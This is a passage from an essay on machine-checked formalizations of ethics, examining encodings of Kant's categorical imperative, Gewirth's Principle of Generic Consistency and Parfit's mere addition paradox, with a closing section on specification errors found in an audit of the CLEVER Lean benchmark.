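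Kantians call a version of this problem the tailoring objection. Singh's example is the bad maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ...", which passes the universal law test because so few people would ever act on it. A condition that excludes names still allows descriptions that only one person fits. In Diekmann's theory, tailoring instead makes sensible maxims fail.

Diekmann's test is more useful when he applies it to one intention at a time. Take the maxim that nobody should lose anything, and the intention of setting one's own wealth to 3. The intention is moral if nobody owns anything, but not if Bob already owns 4, because he would lose 1. In that case, Diekmann's function for finding violations returns Bob as both culprit and victim. But the user has to choose which intentions to test, and that choice involves some moral judgment.

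### Why the consistency of a maxim is too little

A simpler approach would check each maxim for contradictions and permit whatever passes. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, distinguishes three accounts of how the categorical imperative works. The first is "mere consistency". The second treats the imperative as commonsense practical reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. On the third, a person fits a new maxim into what she already accepts, much as people revise their beliefs.

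In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that a consistency test on maxims "may be vacuous", because it might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. The maxim "When I am short of money, I will make a false promise" contains no contradiction until we add that everyone acts on it and that people stop trusting promises once promises are regularly broken. A machine without these additions would permit the false promise and nearly every other maxim.

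Powers suggests adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. The verdicts then depend on which rules the author adds, so the imperative is less purely formal than it looks. This also suggests an easy way to check any automated Kantian argument, which is to delete the facts about trust and run the proof again. If the theory still prohibits false promises, as Singh's does, the argument isn't working the way Kant intended.

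### Treating people as ends

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, model Kant's rule never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Their formalization does not use universal laws. In their models, an action has consequences, some of which are its goals, and each consequence can affect people for better or worse. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. It is permissible if, whenever it treats someone as a means, it also treats them as an end.

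"Treating as a means" has two readings. On the narrow reading, an action treats someone as a means if it affects them through something that helps bring about the action's goal. On the broad reading, it does so if the action or one of its direct consequences affects them. In the trolley problem, an agent can pull a lever to divert a tram from a track with five people to a track with one. The one person's death does nothing to save the five, so on the narrow reading the agent does not treat him as a means and may pull the lever. On the broad reading she does, and since no goal of hers benefits him, she may not pull it.

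So this theory does discriminate, and readers can see which definition produces each verdict. But the broad reading is extremely strict. Suppose someone turns on a light to read, knowing that the light will also please her neighbour. The broad reading makes this impermissible, because the action affects the neighbour and pleasing him was not one of its goals. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the user, and they acknowledge that their theory can't deal satisfactorily with one of Kant's own cases.

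They also wrote a program that applies the definitions. They do not appear to have published a machine-checked consistency proof, but they have less need of one because their models are finite and contain no causal cycles. The program can therefore work out every consequence from the action and the background facts, then check whether the action is permissible.

### Olson's universal laws

Olson returned to the Formula of Universal Law in April 2026. Like Singh, Olson follows Korsgaard's reading, but Olson's logic applies "permissible" and "impermissible" to doing an act for a purpose, which gives the goal a role it lacks in Singh's theory. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from supposing that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because authors could tailor the circumstances to get the verdicts they want.

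The logic also separates two kinds of contradiction. Karli wants to make a false promise to get money for a trip. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe her, so she would be willing both that her promise gets her the money and that it doesn't. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception. A contradiction in the will arises if she decides never to help anyone so as to have more leisure. Nobody survives without help, so in willing that nobody help anyone, she wills a world where she is not alive to will anything. This second kind of contradiction leads to a looser duty, to help some people sometimes.

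Olson gives three hand proofs, about false promises, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping others. The paper reports no machine-checked consistency proof. One reason a check would be worthwhile is the rule that if φ → ψ, then anyone who wills φ also wills ψ. Modal logics usually allow this only when φ → ψ is a theorem, but Olson's proofs also apply it to ordinary facts, such as that people stop believing promises once somebody breaks them.

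If the rule is used that freely, nobody can will anything that isn't already the case. Suppose Karli wills to have the money for her trip, but she doesn't have it yet. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if Karli has the money, she doesn't have it" is true. By the rule, she also wills not to have it. But another of Olson's rules says that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, so she can't will to have the money.

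The universal law test then rejects far too much. Olson expects it to permit a surgeon to cut into a consenting patient to save the patient's life. The universal law of this maxim is that everyone who wills a patient's survival cuts into the patient. If the background facts include a worried husband who wills his wife's survival and isn't operating on her, this law is false. The surgeon then can't will it without contradiction, so the surgeon's maxim is impermissible. The test also rejects any other maxim that not everyone already acts on. Restricting the rule to theorems would avoid this, but the three proofs would then have to include the facts about trust, murder and mutual help among the things Karli wills.

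Another difficulty is that Olson defines what the logic proves partly by what it doesn't prove. Suppose one background fact is that Karli never wills a permissible maxim, and take a maxim that is otherwise harmless. If the maxim is permissible, Karli doesn't will it, so supposing that she does leads to a contradiction, which makes the maxim impermissible by Olson's test. But if it is impermissible, that contradiction disappears, and the test makes the maxim permissible. A consistency proof would have to exclude background facts of this kind or keep claims about permissibility out of the test.

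## What did a machine check find in Gewirth's proof of the supreme moral principle?

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to complete Kant's project of grounding morality in reason alone. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires every agent to respect all agents' rights to freedom and well-being. These rights are "generic" because people need freedom and well-being whatever they are trying to do. *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (Beyleveld, 2011) lists life, food, health and freedom of thought among the basic needs, and adds accurate information as something people need to act successfully.

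Gewirth claimed that anyone who rejects the principle contradicts the fact that she is an agent. If he was right, the argument should convince even people who care about nobody else, and the principle should also bind machines that act for purposes. For this reason, *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) proposes to base AI safety on the principle.

### An argument in the first person

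Deryck Beyleveld, the argument's main defender, set it out in numbered steps. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, worked from six of them and kept his numbers:

- **(1)** I act voluntarily for some purpose E, so I am an agent.
- **(2)** E is good, in the sense that I value it.
- **(3)** I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
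- **(4)** My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- **(5)** I have a right to my freedom and well-being, even if nobody else does.
- **(13)** Every agent has a right to her freedom and well-being.

The meaning of steps (1) to (5) depends on who is speaking. If Ann asserts (5), for example, she claims a right for herself. The philosopher David Kaplan developed a logic for words like "I", in which a sentence is true or false only relative to a context and a world. His contexts specify a speaker, a world, a place and a time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller keep only the speaker and the world.

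A sentence is indexically valid if, in every context, it is true at that context's own world. For example, "I am speaking" is true whenever somebody says it, but it isn't a necessary truth, since the speaker could have kept quiet. This notion suits Gewirth's argument because he held that agents cannot deny certain claims from their own point of view. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write ⌊φ⌋ᴰ for "φ is indexically valid". They also add an operator □ᴰ, which expresses the same thing inside a formula and can be read "it is a priori that".

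### The premises

The encoding leaves four relations undefined: acting on a purpose, needing something for a purpose, being good for someone, and interfering with a state of affairs. It defines an agent as anyone who acts on some purpose. Three axioms come from Gewirth: whatever someone acts for is good for her, whatever she needs for a good purpose is also good for her, and everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.

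None of these contains an "ought", so they cannot establish a right by themselves. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that Gewirth's argument was missing three premises, about goodness, ability and interference.

**Goodness.** Nothing connected what is good for someone with what ought to be. The axiom they added is:

⌊∀φ a. ◇φ → O(φ | □ᴰ Good a φ)⌋ᴰ

In words, the premise is that in every context, for every state of affairs φ and every individual a, if φ is possible, then φ ought to be, given that it is a priori that φ is good for a. They describe it as the intuitive idea of "seeking the good" and as the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work.

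**Ability.** The logic already proves that whatever ought to be is possible, but the argument needs the stronger principle that if φ ought to be, then it ought to be that φ is possible. This is close to Gewirth's own statement that if I ought to do X, "I ought not to be prevented from doing X".

Under Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's interference axiom, somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state holds in none of the alternatives still open. The "only if" half is natural for successful interference, but the "if" half is odder, because it implies that when a flood leaves Ann no way to keep her well-being, somebody is interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller require the axiom to hold at every world. When they made it only indexically valid, their tools could neither prove nor refute the argument.

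They also added an axiom that anyone who is an agent is one a priori, so if Bob counts as an agent from his own standpoint, he also counts as one from Ann's. They added two final axioms, that each person could have freedom and well-being and that each person could lack them, because in Carmo–Jones logic nothing impossible or unavoidable is obligatory.

With these premises, (5) follows from (4) in a few steps. If Ann's freedom and well-being are a priori good for her, the goodness axiom implies that she ought to have them. By the ability axiom, it ought to be possible for her to have them. By the interference axiom, this is possible exactly when nobody interferes, so it ought to be that nobody interferes. The encoding defines her having a right as this last claim, using the logic's "ideal" obligation.

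### What the tools returned

Before adding any ethics, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller ruled out the collapses of actual obligation and necessity mentioned earlier, and a collapse of ideal obligation. Nitpick also found countermodels to the collapses of actual obligation and necessity when only indexical validity was required. Nitpick found a model of the extended logic, but Nunchaku, Isabelle's other model finder, reported none.

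They then checked consistency as they added the premises. At first, Nitpick found a model with only one world. After they added the axioms saying that people could have or lack freedom and well-being, Nitpick found no one-world model but did find one with two worlds. The model of the full theory has one context, two worlds and one individual, so the only person who could interfere with that individual's freedom is the individual herself.

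Isabelle accepted the proof, which takes under a second to check on a laptop. But the theorem of October 2018 is weaker than step (13). It says that from each person's perspective, if she is an agent, she has a right to freedom and well-being. So Ann and Bob must each claim the right for themselves, but it does not follow that Ann must grant Bob's claim. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the stronger theorem that, from every perspective, every agent has the right. The current version of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2026) labels the two variants "weak" and "strong", and uses the strong one to show that if X and Y each regard themselves as agents, Y must accept that nobody ought to interfere with X's freedom.

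Benzmüller and colleagues call the faults that the provers exposed "minor". That may be fair for the premise about ability, but the goodness axiom is not a minor addition.

### A duty to interfere

The goodness axiom makes everything that could go either way obligatory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not report this consequence, but it follows from their published axioms in a few steps. Take any state of affairs that could hold or fail to hold, such as Ann's losing her freedom:

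1. It is possible, so by the goodness axiom it ought to be, given that it is a priori good for Ann.
2. In Carmo–Jones logic, nothing is obligatory given a condition that holds at no world. So there is a world where it is a priori good for Ann that she loses her freedom.
3. Whether something is a priori does not vary between worlds. So it is a priori good for her at every world, and the condition in step 1 excludes nothing.
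4. Her loss of freedom is therefore obligatory in the context of all worlds. By condition 5(e), it remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible, including the one that determines ideal obligations. So it ideally ought to be that Ann loses her freedom.

At every speaker's own world, "φ ideally ought to be" is equivalent to "φ is possible but not necessary", so the word "ought" adds nothing. This holds for any φ, not only in the example.

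The theory does prove that Ann has a right to freedom, meaning that it ought to be that nobody interferes with it. But an ideal obligation can always be broken, so it must be possible for somebody to interfere. The four steps above then imply that it ought to be that somebody interferes. These two duties don't produce a contradiction, because the logic combines duties only when they can be fulfilled together, so the theory passed the consistency check.

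Rerunning the collapse test on the finished theory would not have revealed the problem either. "If P, then P is obligatory" still has a countermodel, because P could be unavoidable, and nothing unavoidable is obligatory. Searching for a model in which one avoidable thing is obligatory and another is not would have revealed the problem, because the finished theory has no such model from any speaker's standpoint.

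To reach step (4), the printed proof needs some purpose that is a priori good for the speaker. It cites the goodness axiom and a lemma of the logic instead of the expected E, the purpose she acts on, and never returns to steps (1) and (2). The goodness axiom yields (4) directly, so Gewirth's three premises and the agency axiom are all unnecessary. As a result, anything that the encoding counts as an individual has a right to freedom and well-being, whether or not it ever acts.

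The operator □ᴰ makes the axiom very strong when it appears in the condition of an obligation, because a formula that begins with □ᴰ has the same truth value at every world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had included □ᴰ to keep the axiom weak, and thought the proof would be less credible without it.

A small change repairs this: take goodness out of that condition and make it an ordinary premise. The axiom then says that if φ is possible, and it is a priori that φ is good for someone, then φ ought to be. The strong theorem still follows, and now the proof needs the other premises:

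1. Suppose Ann is an agent. By the agency axiom, she is an agent in every context.
2. In each context she acts for some purpose, which is good for her.
3. She needs freedom and well-being for that purpose, so these are good for her in every context, which means that it is a priori that they are good for her.
4. By the repaired axiom, she ought to have them, and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

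The repaired theory also has a model with two worlds and two individuals. In this model, an agent has the right, a non-agent does not, and there is no duty to interfere with the agent's freedom. The theory still inherits the explosion in Carmo–Jones logic once somebody violates a right.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Even the repaired proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Gewirth's critics do not accept all of the premises. Beyleveld writes in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld* that most critics grant that it would be irrational for Ann not to protect what she needs to pursue any purpose, but object to the part of the argument that comes next.

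The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the objection. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he rejected the move from "I need freedom" to "I have a right to it". Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, finds three reasons in Williams's discussion:

- Ann's need gives Ann a reason to oppose interference, but it does not give Bob a reason to refrain. Each can reasonably say "don't interfere with me" without being bound by the other's demand.
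- If not wanting interference were enough for a right, Ann would also have a right to pursue any particular project undisturbed, because she wants her projects to succeed too.
- Ann does not have to lay down a rule for others at all. She can oppose interference while regarding it as neither permitted nor forbidden.

Gewirth called the rights at step (5) "prudential, not moral", because each agent bases them on her own needs. They become moral only when she has to extend them to others. Beyleveld thinks that the word "prudential" has caused the most persistent misunderstanding of the argument. He agrees with the critics that Bob's rights do not follow from Ann's needs. In his version, they follow from what Ann must accept in order to understand what it is to be an agent, and he argues for this in three stages:

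1. Anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. So Ann must accept that she ought to defend her freedom and well-being, unless she is willing to let her ability to act be damaged.
2. She can't keep them if Bob takes them away. So she must hold that he ought not to do so against her will, and this amounts to claiming a right.
3. Suppose she says that she has this right only because of some special feature, such as being called Ann. She would then have to admit that she would lack the right without that feature, even though she would still be an agent. But by stage 2, no agent can consistently deny that she has the right. So she must hold that she has it simply because she is an agent, and that Bob has it too.

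This answers the complaint that Gewirth tries to generalize from Ann's wants. But Williams's objection still seems to apply at stage 2. If Ann ought to defend her freedom, she has a reason to resist Bob, and perhaps to wish that he would stop, but it is less clear why she must think that *he* ought to stop.

In 2011, Beyleveld offered a further argument for this stage. If Ann decided to treat Bob's needs as she treats her own, she would have to accept a duty to protect his freedom, so he would have a right against her. Since she has only extended her attitude to someone else, Beyleveld reasons, her attitude to her own needs must already have been a claim to a right. He calls this "a refutation of all scepticism about stage II", which seems too strong. Bob's claim looks like a right because Ann owes him something, but she may owe it only because she decided to be impartial. She can defend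 her own freedom without anyone else owing her anything.

The disputed step in the encoding is the goodness axiom. Its condition is that something is good *for a*, but its conclusion is only that the thing ought to be, with no person specified. This turns Ann's need into a demand on everyone, which is the step Williams denies. The axioms on ability and interference then specify the demand as a duty not to interfere. The encoded right also uses a single ideal "ought", so it can't represent Gewirth's distinction between a prudential right and a moral one.

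The same axiom makes the step from (5) to (13) too easy. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that this generalization is purely logical and assumes no universal moral principle. The last inference is ordinary logic, but the goodness axiom already covers every individual in every context, so what is necessarily good for Bob also ought to be the case from Ann's standpoint. None of the axioms refers to the speaker, and the proof of the strong theorem begins with an arbitrary individual called "I", who need not be the person speaking.

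Testing Beyleveld's reply would require a different encoding, with an "ought" marked with the agent whose reasons it expresses and an operator for "Ann must accept that φ, or she misunderstands what it is to be an agent". Beyleveld already writes such claims in brackets with the agent's name attached, but □ᴰ does not refer to any particular agent. One could then give Isabelle his first stage as a premise and his second as a conjecture. A countermodel would show that the second stage needs a further premise about why Ann's reasons bind Bob.

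## Can a machine check locate the fault in a paradox of population ethics?

Gewirth's critics can point to the step they reject. The mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder to fault because each of its claims looks right by itself. It compares three possible populations. With the numbers that Pomona College (2021) uses in an ethics course, they are:

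| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

Any welfare above 0 counts as a life worth living. Three comparisons then seem plausible:

- P0: A is better than B, since everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.
- P1: A+ is at least as good as A. The original 100 people are no worse off, and adding lives worth living can't make things worse.
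- P2: B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.

If "better than" is transitive, these claims can't all be true. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+, which means A+ is not at least as good as A.

One could give up P0 and say that B is better than A. But the same reasoning then applies to B, with 200 people added at 0.32 and everyone then leveled at 0.64. After 20 rounds there are about 105 million people, each with a welfare of about 0.01. If every round is an improvement, this enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, accepts it.

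### Populations as conditional obligations

Parent and Benzmüller formalized the paradox in system E, in a case study they describe as the first of its kind. System E ranks possible worlds, so each population becomes a proposition that is true at the worlds where that population exists. "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permitted given that A or B exists, which holds when A exists in at least one of the best worlds where A or B does. "A is better than B" adds that B is forbidden under the same condition, O(¬B|A∨B).

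A permission requires a best world, so P0–P2 can't hold vacuously, as the data-protection norms could in system E.

"Best" can mean optimal or maximal. A world is optimal if it is at least as good as every other world under consideration, and maximal if none of them is better. The two meanings differ only when two worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

The choice affects what P1 means. Suppose A and A+ each exist at one world, and these two worlds are incomparable. Then neither world is optimal but both are maximal, so P1 is false on the optimal reading and true on the maximal one. P1 therefore means "A+ is at least as good as A" on the optimal reading, but only "A+ is not worse than A" on the maximal one.

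The weaker claim, that A+ is not worse than A, is the more plausible of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* calls it reasonable to hold that A+ is better than A "or, at least, not worse", and Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* also states the principle as "at least not worse". Parent and Benzmüller infer "at least as good" from "not worse", which is valid only if A and A+ are comparable.

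### Weakening transitivity

Full transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Parent (2024), in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, studies four weaker conditions from the theory of rational choice. Each allows some pattern among three options that full transitivity forbids:

- **Quasi-transitivity** requires only "better than" to be transitive. For example, x may be exactly as good as y, and y exactly as good as z, while x and z are incomparable.
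- **Interval order** treats each option as a stretch of a scale instead of a point. One option is better than another only if its whole stretch lies higher. If x covers 6 to 8, y covers 4 to 7 and z covers 2 to 5, then x is as good as y and y is as good as z, but x is better than z. This suits differences that are too small to notice one at a time.
- **Acyclicity** forbids only loops in which every option is better than the next. So x may be better than y, and y better than z, while z is as good as x.
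- **Suzumura consistency** also forbids loops in which some of the steps are ties, as long as at least one is not. It still allows x to be better than y, and y better than z, while x and z are incomparable.

Parent and Benzmüller imposed three of these conditions on the ranking of worlds and ran Isabelle's tools on P0–P2. They report no test of Suzumura consistency.

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimal reading | Maximal reading |
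|---|---|---|
| None | Model | Model |
| Acyclicity | Model | Model |
| Quasi-transitivity | Model | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Transitivity | Contradiction | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds |
| Transitivity, with all worlds comparable | Contradiction | Contradiction |

They also tried a rule by the philosopher David Lewis that does not require any world to be best. According to *Theory mere_addition_lewis*, the Isabelle file for that rule, it gives much the same outcome as the optimal reading.

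The contradiction from transitivity on the optimal reading is short:

1. By P1, there is a world p where A+ exists that is at least as good as every world with A or A+.
2. By P0, some world with A is at least as good as every world with B. By transitivity, so is p.
3. So p is one of the best worlds where A+ or B exists. But by P2, A+ doesn't exist in any of those.

These steps use only the half of P0 on which A is *at least as good as* B, so they still work if A and B are equally good.

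The failure of the interval order condition is informative because people often blame this sort of paradox on small differences that add up unnoticed. Suppose each population exists at one world and occupies an interval on the scale rather than a point. If A lies wholly above B, and B lies wholly above A+, then A lies wholly above A+ and P1 is false, so using intervals doesn't remove the paradox.

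### What the models look like

The model that Nitpick found without any condition on the ranking has three worlds and fits the pattern that acyclicity allows. A exists at the first world, B at the second and A+ at the third. The first world is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and the third is exactly as good as the first.

In the printed model, A is also true at the third world. No world can contain both exactly 100 people and exactly 200, but the encoding has no axiom to exclude this. This is harmless here, since P0–P2 still hold if we make A false at that world.

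Quasi-transitivity needs a stranger model. The informal derivation of the paradox used only the transitivity of "better than", so if each population exists at exactly one world, quasi-transitivity leads to a contradiction on both readings. A model with distinct populations therefore needs at least two versions of one of them. The file *Theory mere_addition_opt* records that Nitpick found a model with four worlds. One can build such a model from a world with A, a world with A+, and two worlds with B:

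- The world with A is better than both worlds with B.
- The second world with B and the world with A+ are incomparable.
- All other pairs are equally good.

Of the three worlds where A+ or B exists, only the first world with B is optimal. The world with A+ isn't optimal because it is not at least as good as the second world with B. So B counts as better than A+ even though no world with B is better than the world with A+, which hardly seems to vindicate P2.

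Every finite model of P0–P2 with quasi-transitivity must contain incomparable worlds. This is because the two readings coincide when all worlds are comparable, and P0–P2 have no finite model with quasi-transitivity on the maximal reading.

### Where the finite search ran out

On the maximal reading, Nitpick found no model with transitivity, and the provers derived a contradiction only when Parent and Benzmüller limited the number of worlds to seven. With more worlds, the tools ran out of time. Even for seven worlds, Benzmüller and Parent (2024) note in *Theory mere_addition_max* that Sledgehammer found a proof but "reconstruction fails". Isabelle therefore never checked this part of the result.

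Parent and Benzmüller settled the general case by hand. Their argument assumes only quasi-transitivity:

1. By P1, there is a world p with A+ such that no world with A or A+ is better.
2. By P2, A+ is forbidden when the choice is between A+ and B, so some world with A+ or B is better than p. It can't contain A+, so it contains B.
3. By P0, B is forbidden when the choice is between A and B, so some world with A or B is better than the one in step 2. It is also better than p, so it can't contain A, and therefore contains B.
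4. Step 3 now applies to this new world, and so on forever.

None of these worlds can appear twice, because "better than" has no loops. P0–P2 therefore require an infinite series of worlds with B, each better than the last.

Such a model exists even with full transitivity. It has two groups of worlds, and no world in one group is comparable with any world in the other. In the first group, a world with A is better than a single world with B. In the second, a world with A+ is worse than every world in an endless series of worlds with B, each better than the last. In the choice between A and B, only the world with A is unbeaten. Between A+ and B, only the world with B from the first group is unbeaten, and between A and A+ both are. All three comparisons hold, but P0 and P2 are true because of different worlds with B, and no world with B is both worse than the world with A and better than the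 world with A+.

A theorem by the logician Lou Goble, which Parent reports, also gives a general reason to expect such a model. It shows that, on the maximal reading, we can turn any model of system E, including the three-world model above, into one with a transitive ranking in which the same formulas hold. The construction makes infinitely many copies of the worlds. A consistent set of comparisons therefore stays consistent when we add transitivity, provided that we allow infinitely many worlds.

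Earlier work had left open whether a formula with a transitive model on the maximal reading must also have a finite one. Parent and Benzmüller used their hand proof to show that it need not. The failed search was useful because it drew attention to the difference between finite and infinite models, which they say had gone unnoticed.

They consider keeping transitivity and accepting the endless series, but call this questionable because such series can cause deontic explosion.

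They also recommend quasi-transitivity in their summary as a way out of the paradox, whatever "best" means. If "best" means maximal, this is misleading, because quasi-transitivity helps only if there are infinitely many worlds, and then full transitivity works too.

### A less extreme solution?

Larry Temkin argued in 1987 that giving up the transitivity of "better than" could block the paradox. Parent and Benzmüller present their weaker conditions as a less extreme alternative. But those conditions apply to the ranking of worlds, while Temkin is mainly concerned with comparisons between populations. In every model of P0–P2, A is better than B and B is better than A+, but A is not better than A+. So "better than" is not transitive between populations in any of these models, whatever conditions the ranking of worlds meets.

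The difference between worlds and populations would matter more if a population could exist in better and worse circumstances. Parfit's comparisons hold other things equal, which suggests one world for each population. In that case quasi-transitivity no longer allows a model, and acyclicity is the only condition in the table that does.

Acyclicity does not rule out the money pump, a standard argument against intransitive preferences. Someone who has A is willing to swap it for A+, which is just as good. She would then pay a little to swap A+ for B, and a little more to swap B for A, so she would end up with A again but less money. Parent cites the economist Walter Bossert's view that Suzumura consistency is "exactly" what is needed to prevent this.

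On the maximal reading, Suzumura consistency also allows a model of P0–P2 with one world for each population. In this model, A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A and A+ are incomparable. Parent and Benzmüller don't discuss it, but it seems the most attractive of the finite models. It matches the cautious claim that A+ is not worse than A, and someone who refuses to swap incomparable options can't be led through a cycle of swaps. The drawback is that A is still not better than A+, even though A is better than B and B is better than A+.

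Whether that consequence is acceptable depends on arguments that no one has assessed with a prover. Temkin's argument rests on the view that how bad an inequality is depends on the alternative. On this view, the inequality in A+ doesn't count against it when we compare it with A, because it arises only through the addition of worthwhile lives. It does count against A+ when we compare it with B, where the same number of people are equally well off. If so, A+ has no fixed value, and there is little reason to expect transitivity. *Is equality essentially comparative?* (Weber, 2007) rejects this view and therefore Temkin's argument.

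Another argument doesn't involve equality. In *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, Carlson quotes an example by Stuart Rachels that begins with one year of excruciating agony. The next outcome is 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on to 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, yet the year of agony seems worse than the 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain.

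Defenders of transitivity, such as Donald Davidson and John Broome, regard it as a conceptual truth about "better". *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* argues against examples like Rachels's by applying their reasoning to mixtures of good and bad experiences. The reasoning then implies that something good is worse than something that isn't, which the paper takes to be impossible. This is a strong reply to Rachels, but it does not answer Temkin's argument from equality.

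Temkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. According to the review of *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he claims only that we must give up something that now seems obvious, and that it might be transitivity. Each alternative to giving up transitivity has its own problems. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that average utilitarianism implies P1 is false, because adding the extra people lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.7. But adding one person with a miserable life at −1 would lower it only to 0.98, so on this theory it is better to add the miserable life than 100 good ones.

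Weakening transitivity may not be enough for population ethics as a whole either. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves an impossibility result without assuming that the ranking is transitive or that all populations are comparable. Its consistency conditions are acyclicity and transitivity of equal goodness, and the three-world model above satisfies both. Anyone who generalizes that model would still face the new result.

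### Checked proofs in social choice

Economists proposed quasi-transitivity and acyclicity to avoid Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem. The theorem belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. Machine checking has been used for longer in that field than in population ethics. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) describes checked proofs of Arrow's theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle and Mizar, and later checks of more recent impossibility theorems.

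The paper also gives a good reason for such work: several published claims in the field were false, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem for more than three candidates and a supposed generalization to infinite populations. Machine checking can't be credited with these corrections, because earlier papers had already supplied the counterexamples, but a proof assistant would not have accepted a proof of any of those claims.

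## What does a passed or failed consistency check leave undecided?

A checked proof settles most of what people want to know about a voting theorem, because the theorem is mathematical from the start. A moral theory starts out as prose, so people have to turn it into axioms before a program can check it, and decide afterwards what the result means for the original theory.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

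The doctor's second rule was that if she tells the relatives, she tells the patient too. Suppose someone types it as r ∧ t instead of r → t. The three rules still have a model, in which she tells everyone and stays, so the theory passes its consistency check. But "she tells the relatives" is now a theorem, though it didn't follow from the original rules.

People who verify software often make this slip. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification, a human-written formal statement of what the program must do. An AI system first writes its own specification from the English and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

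Sosso and colleagues ran AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every problem. They told the agents to flag any task that seemed impossible and to give an argument or a counterexample. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the fault was a slip in writing Lean, most often "and" in place of "if… then". Most of the other faults came from misreading the English.

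Asking for proofs did not reliably expose these faults. When the agents had to write a program for a faulty reference, they noticed the problem only about half the time. In most of the other cases, they produced a program and a correct proof of the wrong statement, which Lean accepted. This happened on 34 problems with Claude, 33 with GPT-5.4 and 24 with Kimi.

Comparing two separately written specifications exposed most of the faults, and this method would carry over to ethics. A second person, or an AI system, could formalize the same text without seeing the first version, then try to prove the two equivalent. Second versions are now easy to produce, at least for simple texts. Over several attempts, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 problems. If the proof of equivalence fails, one version may be wrong, or the text may have two defensible readings, as 13 of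 those problems did. Moral prose is vaguer than a programming exercise and probably has two readings more often.

A proof that two versions are equivalent is limited evidence that either is correct, because both may contain the same mistake. The equivalence may also be vacuous. CLEVER's test counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either, and Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. Any two inconsistent moral theories are likewise equivalent, because each implies every statement, so consistency should be checked before equivalence.

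### Computational hermeneutics

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat formalization as a kind of interpretation. Their method, computational hermeneutics, is named after the theory of interpreting texts. The user lists which sentences an argument should and shouldn't imply, chooses a logic, writes a first version and runs the tools. She then repeatedly revises the premises, the definitions or the logic based on the results, until further changes stop helping. Even a simple argument may need several hundred tests, which would take weeks or months on paper.

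In *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller apply the method to an argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Lowe argues that some abstract beings, such as numbers, exist necessarily, that abstract beings depend on something that isn't itself dependent, and that nothing contingent can explain a necessary being. He concludes that there is a necessary concrete being, which he identifies with God.

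In the first version of Lowe's argument, Nitpick found a countermodel in which a being was abstract at one world and concrete at another, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that abstract beings are necessarily abstract. A later countermodel contained concrete beings that didn't exist, so they added the premise that whatever is concrete exists. They had also strengthened the modal logic with three conditions on the accessibility relation, and Sledgehammer then found a proof that used only one of them, symmetry. The argument therefore depended on three premises that Lowe never stated.

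They then found other valid versions. One treats explanation as the reverse of dependence, which Lowe had explicitly denied. Another leaves out explanation and uses a definition of dependence that Lowe said his argument didn't need. All these versions are valid, so validity can't show which one is Lowe's argument.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, borrow two criteria for choosing between formalizations from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A good formalization should not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and should make as many good ones valid as possible. Singh's version of Kant fails the first criterion, since its proof against lying works equally well against telling the truth.

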